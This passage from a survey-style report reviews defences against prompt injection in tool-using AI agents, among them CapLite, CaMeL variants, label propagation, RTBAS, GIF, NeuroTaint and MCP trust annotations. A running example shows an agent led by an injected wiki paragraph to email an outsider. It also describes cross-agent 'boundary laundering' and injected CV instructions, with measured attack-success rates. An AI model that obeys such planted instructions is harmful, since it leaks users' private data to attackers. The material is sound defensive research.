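CapLite takes its rules from the tools' own descriptions. It treats a tool as read-only if the tool's name and description begin with verbs such as "get" or "search". Verbs such as "send", "create" or "pay" make it a write tool, and CapLite refuses to use a tool it can't classify. In a write tool, every argument counts as an authority field unless the schema marks it as free text, a date or time, or a choice from fixed options. Authority fields, such as recipients, amounts, accounts and file identifiers,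 determine whom or what an action affects. A web address counts as an authority field even in a read-only tool, because fetching it can send data out.

A task then goes through these stages:

1. The Planner sees the request and the tool descriptions and commits to a list of at most ten calls. It may leave arguments blank. Nothing later can add, remove or reorder the writes.
2. The Reader looks things up with read-only calls and can adapt them to what it finds.
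3. The Binder fills each blank by choosing from values that code has extracted from the results. It can't write a value of its own. A separate Composer writes free text such as the body of a message.
4. The Mediator, which is ordinary code, allows a write only if every authority field exactly matches something in the user's request or something the user has confirmed.

Xu and colleagues tried a looser rule than the exact match, letting the agent use a record whose name matched a phrase in the request, such as a file with the title the user had mentioned. An attacker who can create records can give one that title, and this attack succeeded in 23 of 103 attempts. They dropped the idea because a matching title shows what a record contains but not who made it.

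The strictness makes Tilbrook's Monday task awkward. The owners' addresses appear only in the customer database, so the manager would have to confirm them. Sending each owner a separate email would also require a loop, which CapLite's plans don't have.

The manager would at least be confirming particular addresses. Dongol shows why that matters using the example of an agent whose user approves the next use of the send tool, whatever its arguments. An injected call can send private data under that approval and use it up, so the agent can't send the reply the user wanted. If the user approves exact arguments, an injected call gets through only when it matches them.

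CapLite leaves free text unprotected. If a Tilbrook support engineer asks the agent to reply to a ticket and gives its number, the engineer has stated the destination, but CapLite's rules don't keep billing data out of the reply. CaMeL's reader tags could keep it out. Injected text can also change dates and times, the agent's choice of what to look up, and its final answer to the user.

### The comparison on small models

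Xu and colleagues ran CapLite and four other defences on AgentDojo, using the same 15 open-weight models they tested undefended. Thirteen of the models have between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, and the largest has 35 billion. They ran 929 attacks against each model, or 13,935 in all.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Models with none | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Tokens per task |
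|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 (16.7%) | 0 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 (4.9%) | 1 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 (3.1%) | 2 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 (1.5%) | 4 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 (0.1%) | 12 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 15 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

The defences that stopped more attacks generally finished less work. CapLite and CaMeL completed about half as many tasks as the undefended agent when there was no attack. Each still carried out at least one write in about a quarter of the attacked runs, so their security doesn't come from doing nothing. DRIFT's four clean models are less impressive because each completed fewer than a tenth of its tasks.

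CapLite's record of zero successful attacks follows from its design more than from the test. Every attack counted needed a tool call that served the attacker, usually with a value the user never mentioned. Xu and colleagues also wrote two attacks aimed at CapLite's own rules, and all 272 attempts failed. With the Mediator removed, 106 of 7,432 attacks on eight of the models succeeded. When the Planner could add writes after reading, 53 succeeded, because some attackers' goals use only values that appear in the user's request.

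Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between the other defences to what the model writes in each. In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the model writes the permissions, graph or constraints that determine what the agent may do. Attacks get through when these are too generous, so these defences fail open. In CaMeL, the model writes the program that runs, but people write the policies. Usually nothing happens if the program is bad, so CaMeL fails closed. On one model, 68% of CaMeL's runs never produced a working program, and every failed repair used more tokens. Progent's permissions were sometimes too generous, letting attacks through on 14 models, and sometimes too strict, blocking between 25% and 77% of the writes agents attempted under attack.

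Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest, and the undefended agent's rate also rose with model size. Larger models were more likely to follow injections, and the permissions they wrote did not offset this.

It is uncertain how far these results extend. The original tests of the four older defences mainly used large hosted models, on which Progent let through 1.0% of attacks. Xu and colleagues also used the same small model in every role, whereas IPIGuard can use a separate, stronger model for planning. A company that can pay for one planning call to a stronger model per task might get better results than those in the table. Of the two strictest designs, CapLite completed more tasks under attack on average, but CaMeL did better on Gemma-4-12B, which writes CaMeL programs reliably. On that model, CaMeL completed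 55.5% of tasks under attack and CapLite 42.0%, because CaMeL's programs can loop over records and CapLite's plans can't.

The test of CapLite counted every request for confirmation as a failure, but these requests made up only 8% to 12% of failed tasks. In 43% of failures, the Planner had committed to the wrong writes or left some out, which a better model might fix.

### When one agent instructs another

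Companies increasingly split work among several agents, one of which takes the user's request and passes parts of it to specialists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that CaMeL's protection can fail between agents even when each agent uses it.

Their example has three agents. An orchestrator receives a request to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. It gets the data from a database agent and passes a summary to a notification agent, which can send Slack messages and email. The database contains an instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents handle this correctly because the instruction stays in a variable that neither planner sees. But the orchestrator's program then puts the summary into the sentence that tells the notification agent what to do. The notification agent treats that sentence as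 the user's request, so its planner finds two instructions and writes a program that also sends the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove it is possible in any such system with more than one agent and one untrusted tool, if the agents can pass results along in their instructions.

Multi-CaMeL gives each call between agents two channels. One carries a plain-language instruction that the receiving planner reads, and the other carries values that the planner can refer to by name but can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and values keep their tags when they pass between agents.

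Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides each workplace's tools among several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded, ranging from none against GPT-5.5 to 36.1% against GPT-4.1. With CaMeL on each agent separately, an average of 0.2% succeeded, all through boundary laundering. With multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded. All three set-ups ran without policies on values, so an attacker could still have corrupted the arguments of a planned call. The results cover only systems in which every agent has a single superior, not ones where agents talk freely or share a memory.

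CaMeL itself causes most of the loss in performance. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the second channel lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Many failures came from steps that turned out to be necessary only after a result arrived. In others, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a close match instead, and the program, which was already written, continued anyway.

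The agents also needed better documentation than either benchmark provided. CaMeL's planner has to write code that parses a tool's result before it has seen one, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the result and work out its structure. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a full description of the output to every tool, as CaMeL's developers had done. They regard this as a modest, one-time job, and for a benchmark it is, but a company like Tilbrook would have to do it for every connected system and keep the descriptions up to date. Results returned through MCP are also often plain text with no structure to describe.

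### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL checks each call as it comes up, so a forbidden call near the end of a program stops the job after earlier calls have taken effect. But the whole program exists before the first call, so CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, can reject bad plans before anything runs.

It converts the program into a map of every state the run could pass through, including both sides of each branch. It marks each value by origin and gives a derived value the least trusted origin among its inputs. A model checker, a tool that examines every possible path through such a map, then tests rules like this one:

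AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "in every state on every path", so the rule requires a trusted recipient wherever the program sends a direct message. If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path before any tool has run, and CaMeLoT gives it to the planner and asks for a corrected program.

Rules can also cover the order of events, which is hard to do with CaMeL's policies because they check one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent, which may cut a computer off from the network only after someone has approved it and must eventually close every incident ticket it opens. They wrote seven such rules and an unsafe plan to break each one. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, caught all seven plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers had picked rules that CaMeL was not built to express, so the result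 shows what the extension adds but is little evidence of how well CaMeL enforces the rules it was built for.

CaMeLoT could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies for tools that change something. Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on the benchmark's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. The plan failed to do the job under either system in 22 tasks. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, allowing 42 plans and blocking 17. The test included no injections, so all 17 blocked plans were attempts at legitimate work.

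CaMeL can make some of its checks only while the program runs, because nobody knows in advance who will be able to read a particular file or who wrote a particular calendar entry. CaMeLoT treats a value as untrusted whenever it can't determine whether the value is trusted, and it leaves reader tags to CaMeL. Under a rule that every recipient must be trusted, CaMeLoT would reject the Tilbrook program that emails the contact named on the wiki page, even if that contact is an engineer who is allowed to read the list.

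## Estimating which text influenced an action

CaMeLoT would stop Tilbrook's agent from emailing a real engineer because it couldn't determine whether the address was trustworthy. Security researchers call this over-tainting, which means that data gets a more restrictive label than it needs and the agent can't use it for legitimate work.

Language models make the problem worse than in ordinary programs, because any token they read may affect any token they write, and a strict join has to allow for that. Suppose a support engineer has the agent read the valve ticket and then, in the same conversation, asks it to email a colleague the date of a trade fair. The email is now labeled untrusted, even though the ticket has nothing to do with the date. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), carrying labels through a model precisely is an open problem, and for now a system can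 only assume that all the input labels apply to the output.

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) gives some idea of how often that assumption is wrong. It covers 353 pairs from real applications, each linking a place where data enters a prompt to a sensitive operation later in the code. The data did not reach the operation in 243 of the pairs (69%), all of which a strict rule would have marked.

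Some researchers therefore want to estimate which inputs influenced an action and keep only the labels of those inputs. Costa and colleagues agree that strict joins may be too conservative, and say that FIDES could support a more permissive method, although they didn't test one.

### Rerunning the model on less text

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed the method that Costa and colleagues had in mind. Most of the team worked at Microsoft. Their system wraps around an existing model and works in four steps:

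1. It runs the model on all the retrieved documents and keeps the answer for comparison.
2. It works out the strict label, then considers less restrictive ones. For each, it removes the documents that the label doesn't allow and measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer from the rest.
3. It picks a label for which the answer remains almost as likely.
4. It runs the model again on the remaining documents only, and returns the new answer with the new label.

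"Almost as likely" has an exact meaning. If *x* is the prompt, *y* the first answer, *C* all the documents and *C*′ the ones that remain, the system accepts the new label when

U(*y* | *x*, *C*) − U(*y* | *x*, *C*′) ≤ λ

U is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a piece of text, and λ is a tolerance that the developer sets.

Suppose Tilbrook's account manager asks when a customer's warranty ends, and the search returns both the customer's record and the "Known faults" page. The record is enough to produce the answer, so the system drops the page and reruns the model. The date is now trusted, so the agent can put it in an email. This doesn't help with the manager's Monday request, because the agent needs the page to find out which machines are affected.

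The rerun makes the method safe. An injected instruction might make the estimate in step 2 wrong, but the model that writes the final answer never receives the documents that the system removed. The untrusted text can still affect which label the system picks, but that gives an attacker much less influence than getting an instruction into that model's input.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on questions they wrote about pairs of trusted and untrusted news articles. When the search supplied every relevant article, the smaller of two Llama 2 models found a better label in 57% of the cases where one was possible. But in 23% of the cases where it improved the label, it had dropped an article that the correct answer needed. If the system had kept its first answer in those cases, the label would have been wrong. The rerun makes the label right, though the user may get a poorer answer.

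Asking the model which documents it used is simpler but worked badly. In a test with 14 documents per question, the search found exactly the right sets of documents 86% of the time with both models. When asked, the smaller model was exactly right 2% of the time and the larger model 13%.

The search takes few model calls when there are only two labels, such as trusted and untrusted. The number of calls can grow exponentially when there are many labels that can't be ranked against each other.

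### Asking the user only when a rule is broken

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to agents that call tools. It was a response to OpenAI's custom GPTs, which asked users to confirm every call. RTBAS runs a call without asking if it can establish that the call is safe, and otherwise leaves the decision to the user.

Before each step, RTBAS uses a screener to pick out the passages in the conversation that matter for the agent's next action. It joins the labels of those passages and blanks out everything with a more restrictive label. The agent chooses its next tool call from what is left. Ordinary code then compares the joined label with the tool's policy. The call runs if the policy allows it; otherwise, the user has to confirm it. The tool's result inherits the joined label, so the tracking continues into later steps.

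Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model that lists the relevant passages. The other is a small trained network that uses attention scores to give a yes or no for each passage. Attention scores indicate how heavily a model draws on each part of its input. Either screener needs only one pass per step, whereas Siddiqui's search, according to Zhong and colleagues, needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six levels of label.

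A screener can mark too much text, which causes unnecessary prompts, or too little, which hides text the agent needs and may make the task fail. In either case, text hidden from the agent cannot influence a call.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy. But in one Workspace test, the suspect text carried the user's trusted label, so RTBAS didn't track it. Tilbrook's wiki page would cause the same failure if the wiki tool labelled it as internal text.

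The tests had no user to confirm calls, so the researchers treated every flagged call as refused. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. In the Slack suite, the agent completed only 22% and 33% of tasks, respectively. Many of those tasks require the agent to read an outside website and act on what it finds, which Zhong and colleagues consider unsafe without a person's approval. Better screening can't remove these confirmation prompts, because the untrusted text does determine the action.

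A second test used 37 tasks involving private data, such as booking a flight with a stored credit card. Confirming every call led to unnecessary prompts in 11 tasks. The language-model screener reduced that to three tasks and the attention screener to six. Each screener also missed a necessary prompt in four tasks, but RTBAS is designed to hide the private data in such cases instead of sending it. Screening roughly doubled the time and tokens used per task in AgentDojo's Banking suite.

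### Putting a bound on influence

Geometric Information Flow (GIF) estimates how much a passage influenced an action, whereas both of those methods decide whether it did. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hiring agent that reads a CV containing a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a particular salary. The agent obeys, and the method attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's own criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

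A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Suppose we add a little random noise *U* to the embeddings of one passage, leave the rest of the prompt alone, and look at the next token *Y* that the model produces. GIF bounds the mutual information I(*U*; *Y*), which is how much you learn about the noise by seeing the token. If the passage has no effect on the token, the mutual information is zero.

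Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model, because it would mean averaging the model's output over every possible value of the noise. Štorek and colleagues therefore replaced the model with a simpler mathematical channel that responds in the same way to very small changes. This gives an upper bound:

I(*U*; *Y*) ≤ ½ log det(Id + τ*M*) + o(τ)

Here τ is the variance of the noise and Id is the identity matrix. The matrix *M* describes how far each small change to the passage moves the probabilities of the next token. The determinant combines the effects in all directions, so a passage scores highly if changing it can move the output strongly or in many directions. The last term is an error that shrinks faster than τ as the noise gets smaller. Štorek and colleagues proved the bound and checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

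The guarantee is local, meaning that it covers only tiny changes to the text the model actually read. An attacker writes a whole new sentence, and the bound doesn't cover how the model would have behaved with a different one. A passage can even score close to zero after determining the outcome, because *M* shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of its next token. If an injected address leaves the model almost certain, a slight change to the address barely affects the prediction, even though deleting the address would change it completely.

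Calculating *M* in full is also too slow, so the software estimates its overall size from random probes. The bound then holds only with a chosen probability. By the paper's formula, it takes about 400 probes per output token to estimate the size to within 10% with 99% confidence. In a test on a small model, the scores had a relative error of about 36% even at the most thorough setting, but the ranking of the input tokens was almost exactly right at settings that took much less computation.

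The researchers therefore use GIF's ranking to select the one to three most influential passages from an untrusted or private source. A second language model reads them and decides whether to allow the call. Across all the tests, this method scored 0.97 to 1.22 times as high as the same model reading the full transcript. With one passage, it used 27% to 37% as many tokens as the full-transcript method on AgentDojo and MSB, a benchmark of attacks through MCP.

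A company that uses a hosted model can't see the internals that GIF needs. Štorek and colleagues analysed the transcripts with a different model, about 200 times smaller than the one that produced them, and detection accuracy barely changed. This makes the method practical for hosted agents, but the mathematical bound then applies to the small model, not the one that acted.

GIF can also reveal influence that a benchmark misses. In one AgentDojo run, the agent sent an email to the attacker's address but with the wrong contents. AgentDojo counted the attack as a failure, but GIF attributed 31% of the influence on the address to the injected text.

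### Following influence after the event

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool designed to examine an agent's logs after a run and work out which untrusted source led to which action. It doesn't block any actions. It looks for three things that simple text matching misses: rewording, influence on a decision, and text that the agent stored in one session and used in another.

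While the agent runs, NeuroTaint builds a graph of everything the agent read, stored and did. When the agent saves text to its memory, NeuroTaint saves the text's labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves the text, even days later.

For each sensitive action, it then looks for the source's content in the action's arguments, starting with the cheapest test:

1. It searches for a unique marker that it added to the source text when the agent read it.
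2. It looks for sequences of characters that the source and the arguments share.
3. It compares their meanings using sentence embeddings, which give similar numbers to sentences that mean similar things.
4. It repeats that comparison on short pieces of the source, in case the relevant passage is buried in a long page.

If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint tests for causal influence. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as a message that the search found nothing, and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. A "no" counts as evidence that the source caused the call. Both the answer and its confidence score are the model's own estimates.

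At Tilbrook, the marker or the shared text would probably show that the outsider's address came from the wiki page. If the paragraph had instead led the agent to delete a record, the causal test would be more useful, because the call might not contain any of the paragraph's words.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content reaches or influences a sensitive action. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and took the majority verdict. Their baseline was a version of FIDES that reports a flow when it detects a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool.

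| Result on TaintBench | NeuroTaint | FIDES as a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Flows found, out of 200 | 187 (93.5%) | 108 (54.0%) |
| Flows missed | 13 | 92 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| Flows found that needed the causal test, out of 40 | 37 | 17 |

NeuroTaint's results are good, but the baseline, a version of FIDES, is weak. A detector that raised an alarm in every scenario would find all 200 flows, more than the baseline found, and would be right half the time, nearly as often as the baseline. The baseline raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. The real FIDES hides text and blocks calls, which this comparison doesn't test. NeuroTaint and the baseline had almost identical scores on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two existing benchmarks that label unsafe actions instead of flows.

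Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved text that the agent had reworded repeatedly or retrieved from memory, until too little of the original remained to match. Most of the false alarms came from actions that merely concerned the same topic as the untrusted source or used facts the model already knew.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the flows in the benchmark's answer key. Some of the missed flows never happened, because a stronger model sometimes refuses before the text can influence anything, and the benchmark still counts those cases as misses.

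### Deciding which actions need a check

All of these methods need a list of sensitive actions. If the list is too broad, they will cause unnecessary blocks and prompts even when their labels are accurate. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) argues that the type of operation alone doesn't show whether an action is dangerous.

Cui's example has three tools that each run a system command. The first puts the agent's input into the command. The second overwrites the input with a fixed value, so the agent can't affect what runs. The third accepts the input only if it is on an approved list. A rule that treats every system command as dangerous would not distinguish between these tools.

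Cui's program, AgentSecGraph, reads source code without running it. For each sensitive operation, it records whether an agent can reach the operation, which input may influence it, whether that input crosses a trust boundary, which safeguards are visible, and what outside effect the operation could have.

Across 67 agent projects, the program found 23,866 candidate operations and evidence that some input could influence 41% of them. The other 59% aren't necessarily safe, because the analysis follows data only through nearby code and is less precise for JavaScript than for Python. The program also found a possible safeguard in 13% of the operations, but these safeguards may not work.

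Cui also examined 22 behaviours closely enough to reproduce them. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had safeguards that held under the conditions tested. The sample is too small to estimate how common vulnerabilities are, but it shows that a list of operations alone could raise many alarms about behaviours that have safeguards.

This kind of analysis could show Tilbrook that one email tool always sends to the same internal address, while another accepts any recipient. The company could then reserve its strictest checks for the second tool. AgentSecGraph examines the code rather than what the agent did, so it wouldn't block an email or explain one already sent.

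### When the estimate is wrong

The main objection to estimating influence is that an estimate can miss a real influence, so it offers only a probability where FIDES offers a firm guarantee. NeuroTaint missed 6.5% of the flows in its own benchmark, far more than Willison's 1%.

An attacker could also try to increase that rate by writing text that influences the agent but scores low. Cai and colleagues fixed TaintBench's scenarios before they compared detectors, and Štorek and colleagues used attacks from existing benchmarks, so neither set of results shows how well the methods work against someone trying to evade them.

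Supporters reply that labels are no use if a company switches them off. Costa and colleagues' basic planner completed roughly half as many tasks under strict checks, and few companies would accept that for long. Zhong and colleagues warn that constant prompts may cause approval fatigue and also lead users to give up on the system. None of these papers measured how often companies turn label checks off.

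The objection applies to some of the designs much more than to others, because an error has different consequences in each.

| Method | When it acts | What happens if it misses an influence |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive propagation | Before it returns an answer | The model answers again without the text, perhaps less well |
| RTBAS | Before each tool call | The agent works without the text, and the task may fail |
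| GIF with a second model | Before a tool call, if the company uses it as a gate | A harmful call may go ahead |
| NeuroTaint | After the run | The investigator doesn't find the source |

Siddiqui's and Zhong's methods keep most of the guarantees of strict labels because they use the estimate only to decide what the model may read. They still depend on correct labels and can't help with tasks that need the untrusted text, but they let a company block fewer calls without accepting leaks in return. Using GIF as a gate does mean accepting leaks, because its estimate determines what the second model receives before approving a call. GIF is better suited to choosing which calls to review more closely, with a strict rule still applied to the calls that could do the most damage.

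An investigator can tolerate errors that a gate cannot. A false lead wastes some time, but a person can check NeuroTaint's suggested path against the logs before acting on it. The logs must be reliable, though. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found that few reported records protected against tampering.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish between what influenced an action and what justified it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Tilbrook's investigator would need to know both that the wiki page led the agent to email an outsider and that nothing in the account manager's request called for that recipient. NeuroTaint could help with the first part, but its graph would begin when the agent read the page. Tracing the text back to the support inbox would depend on what records the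 wiki, issue tracker and helpdesk had kept.

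## Whether a label survives the trip between systems

FIDES, CaMeL and most other agent defences start from a label that a tool attaches when it returns data, and they discard the label when the run ends. No published account of the documented attacks mentions a business system that stores such labels between runs. A tool that reads Tilbrook's wiki therefore has to assign a new label to the text, after three other programs have copied it.

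Supporters of labels disagree about how the tool should assign them. Some would distrust everything from a system that outsiders can reach. Others want each record to carry its origin from system to system, which gives more precise labels but depends on every product's maker supporting it.

### What a tool can find out at each stop

Suppose Tilbrook had an MCP server for each system, so that its agent could read the outsider's paragraph at any stage. Suppose also that each server accurately returns whatever its system has recorded.

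| Where the agent reads the paragraph | Author on record | What the server could learn by following links | Label it would attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk ticket | The outsider, by email | Nothing it lacks | Untrusted |
| Issue tracker | The connector's service account | The outsider's address, from the linked ticket | Trusted if it goes by the account, untrusted if it opens the ticket |
| Wiki page | The scheduled job's account | The same address, by way of the issue number and then the ticket | Trusted if it goes by the account, untrusted if it follows both links |

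From the second hop on, the author field shows only the last program that wrote the text. Most companies trust their own programs, so each automatic copy can make the stranger's paragraph look more trustworthy.

Following the links is possible but awkward. The wiki server would need access to the issue tracker and the helpdesk, and code that recognises issue numbers in ordinary prose. The trace stops if someone has deleted the ticket. Even a complete trace only lists the outsiders whose words went into the page. It can't match them to particular sentences, because the Friday summary mixed quotations with new text. The whole page therefore has to take the most restrictive label of any issue in it.

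### Distrusting the whole connector

A company can avoid this investigation by marking everything from a connector as untrusted. Microsoft describes a way to do this for servers that supply no labels, without anyone having to write labelling code. The agent's software reads the hints on each tool, then marks results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. It also treats each result as possibly containing anything in the tool's arguments.

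This rule would not apply to Tilbrook's wiki if its developer had marked the wiki tool as closed-domain. To be safe, Tilbrook would have to ignore the hint and distrust every system that receives copies from another system outsiders can write to. In many companies, nearly every system receives such copies.

The rule is safe because it needs no record of authorship, but it treats an engineer's note and a stranger's complaint on the same page alike. In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) compared it with a finer rule in 13 scripted actions, such as paying a bill while unrelated outside text was also in the conversation. The coarse rule distrusted the whole conversation and allowed none of the actions. The finer rule checked where each security-critical argument came from, and replaced an attacker's value when a trusted source supplied the right one. It blocked every attacker's value and completed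 nine of the actions. Ouyang and Hou built these cases to show the difference, so the size of the gap means little, but the reason for it applies to real work. The agent had the trusted bill, and the coarse rule could not distinguish it from the outside text beside it.

### Labels on each record

GitHub already labels individual records in one of its products, and it has an advantage that Tilbrook's wiki lacks, because it stores both the text and the author's relationship to the project. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* sets out five levels of trust:

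- "Merged" covers code changes that have gone into the project's main branch.
- "Approved" covers content from owners, members and collaborators.
- "Unapproved" covers other contributors, including people contributing for the first time.
- "None" covers anonymous users and newcomers with no history.
- "Blocked" covers accounts that the project has barred.

The person setting up an agent chooses a minimum level. According to GitHub's documentation, a gateway then checks each item a tool returns, removes those below the minimum before the model receives them, and logs what it removed. A maintainer can raise a stranger's issue to "approved" by adding a label or an emoji reaction, and a disapproving reaction overrides an approving one. These endorsements stay with the issue, so a later agent can use a judgement made weeks earlier.

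However, everything in a private repository counts as approved. If a company copied its support tickets into issues in a private repository, text written by outsiders would count as approved because of where it was stored. Microsoft says GitHub's MCP server makes the same choice, treating issues from private repositories as trusted. But gokhanarkan, a GitHub developer, proposed labelling every issue that a search returns as untrusted, because users write issues. Two tools on one server could then label the same issue differently. Either choice is defensible, depending on whether outside text ever gets into the private repository, but another vendor can't make much use of a "trusted" label until it knows which choice was made.

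GitHub's design is easy to extend to other sources. A piece of code called a guard assigns tags to a product's data, and a separate checker compares sets of tags without interpreting them. GitHub Next gives Jira as an example of a source that would need its own guard, while the checker and its rules would stay the same. But a Jira guard could only work from what Jira holds. For a synced ticket, that might be the connector's account, and the guard would need a rule for tagging tickets from that account.

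### An internal comment with outside readers

Copying data between systems also changes who can read what an agent writes. In Zenity's Cursor case, a sync between Jira and Zendesk could copy a Jira comment back into the outsider's support conversation.

Suppose Tilbrook's connector worked in both directions too. The agent has read a billing record that only support and finance may see, and it proposes a comment on the valve issue that the tracker shows only to support. A permitted-flow check looks up the comment's readers in the tracker, finds {support}, which is correct within the tracker, and allows the call. The connector then copies the comment to the helpdesk, and the actual set of readers becomes {support, customer}.

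Microsoft's prototype has a policy of this kind for its Teams chat service. Before the agent posts a message, the policy looks up the channel's current members on the server. If some of them aren't allowed to read the content and untrusted text has influenced the call, it prompts the user. This is much better than a fixed list of safe channels, because membership changes. For a synced issue, the lookup would need the sync settings as well as the issue's permissions.

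Better records of origin would not help here, because they cover only what has already happened to the data, and somebody may switch on a sync after the agent has written the comment. Tilbrook would need an up-to-date list of its syncs that a policy can query. Zenity's advice to check which sources feed each connected system is a start on that list, but it covers only incoming text.

### The MCP proposal for marking results

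The main attempt to give different vendors a common way to pass on this information is SEP-1913, Trust and Sensitivity Annotations, a proposed change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote it. According to the MCP project, the proposal came from gaps that the two companies ran into while using MCP in production.

MCP's existing hints describe a tool, whereas the proposed ones would describe the data in a given result. *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, by gyorgy, lists a sensitivity level of low, medium or high, a mark for private data, a mark for malicious activity, and an attribution field. A summary of the proposal from November 2025, on the page for Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, adds an open-world mark for results, similar to the one tools already have. It also allows individual items to be marked when a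 result mixes several sources.

GitHub's experimental labels for issue searches show why it helps to label each item separately. In the change that gokhanarkan proposed, a search across several repositories gets one label, the join of the labels for all of them. One match in a private repository can therefore restrict the public matches too. If each item had its own label, the agent's software could hide or drop the private match and use the others freely.

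The proposal also has rules for combining marks. As Model Context Protocol (2026) summarises them, sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, a yes-or-no mark applies to the whole if it applies to any part, and attributions accumulate. If Tilbrook's agent reads a low-sensitivity ticket and then a high-sensitivity customer record, the session is marked highly sensitive from then on and attributed to both sources. The agent's software would have to keep track of the combined marks itself, because MCP requests are now independent of each other.

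The marks can accompany requests as well as results, so they could carry the text's origin from one system to the next. If the Friday job wrote the "Known faults" page through MCP, its request could include a mark showing that the text came partly from outside. The wiki would then have to store that information with the page and return it on Monday. This would not help with the earlier hop, from the helpdesk to the issue tracker, because an ordinary connector that copies records between two products need not use MCP.

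SEP-1913 has not become part of the protocol. In May 2026, it was not among the 32 final and four accepted proposals in Model Context Protocol's official index, *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*. In July it was still a draft, which means it had a sponsor and was under informal review. Formal review and a working reference implementation would come later. kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK* offered code that could become such an implementation, including a module that carries marks along a chain of tools.

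Morrow and Reichel also lead the interest group discussing the proposal. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* limits the group to making recommendations, and lists as an open question whether tool results should carry annotations at all.

### Whether a server's own word is worth having

The standard objection to these marks is that each server writes its own. When MCP's designers were considering the first hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that software should ignore all hints from untrusted servers. gyorgy applies the objection to SEP-1913, since a server that misdescribes its tools can misdescribe its data just as easily. gyorgy thinks the new marks would let honest servers express more but wouldn't help identify servers that lie.

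The maintainers concede most of this. They say Model Context Protocol separates hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one, and they advise anyone who needs a guarantee against data leaving to use network controls or a sandbox. They defend hints on narrower grounds. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to trust those servers' hints and can base its policies on them. A policy engine can also compare hints with other evidence. And if a tool is marked as returning untrusted data, the agent's software can require more approvals for the rest of the session, however the model interprets the text.

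I think the reply holds for a company in Tilbrook's position, which chooses and runs its own servers.

But the objection and the reply both concern servers that might send false information, and Tilbrook's wiki server would mislead the agent even while reporting its records accurately.

Microsoft has built prototypes without waiting for the proposal. They put labels in an existing MCP metadata field, which the maintainers recommend for trying out new ideas. A label can apply to a whole result or to one part of it, such as the body of a message. The drawback is that off-the-shelf software ignores labels it doesn't recognise.

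### Signed instructions

Once a system has attached a label, a digital signature can show whether anyone has altered it since. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, sign the instructions that pass through an agent. Each new instruction carries the signature of the one it came from, a copy of the user's original request, and a policy that can only get stricter:

new policy = parent's policy ∩ tool's policy ∩ organisation's policy

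The new instruction may use a resource only if all three policies allow it and none forbids it. If the account manager's request rules out access to passwords, no later step can restore it, however many agents the work passes through. Rajagopalan and Rao prove this from the way the policies combine, so it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

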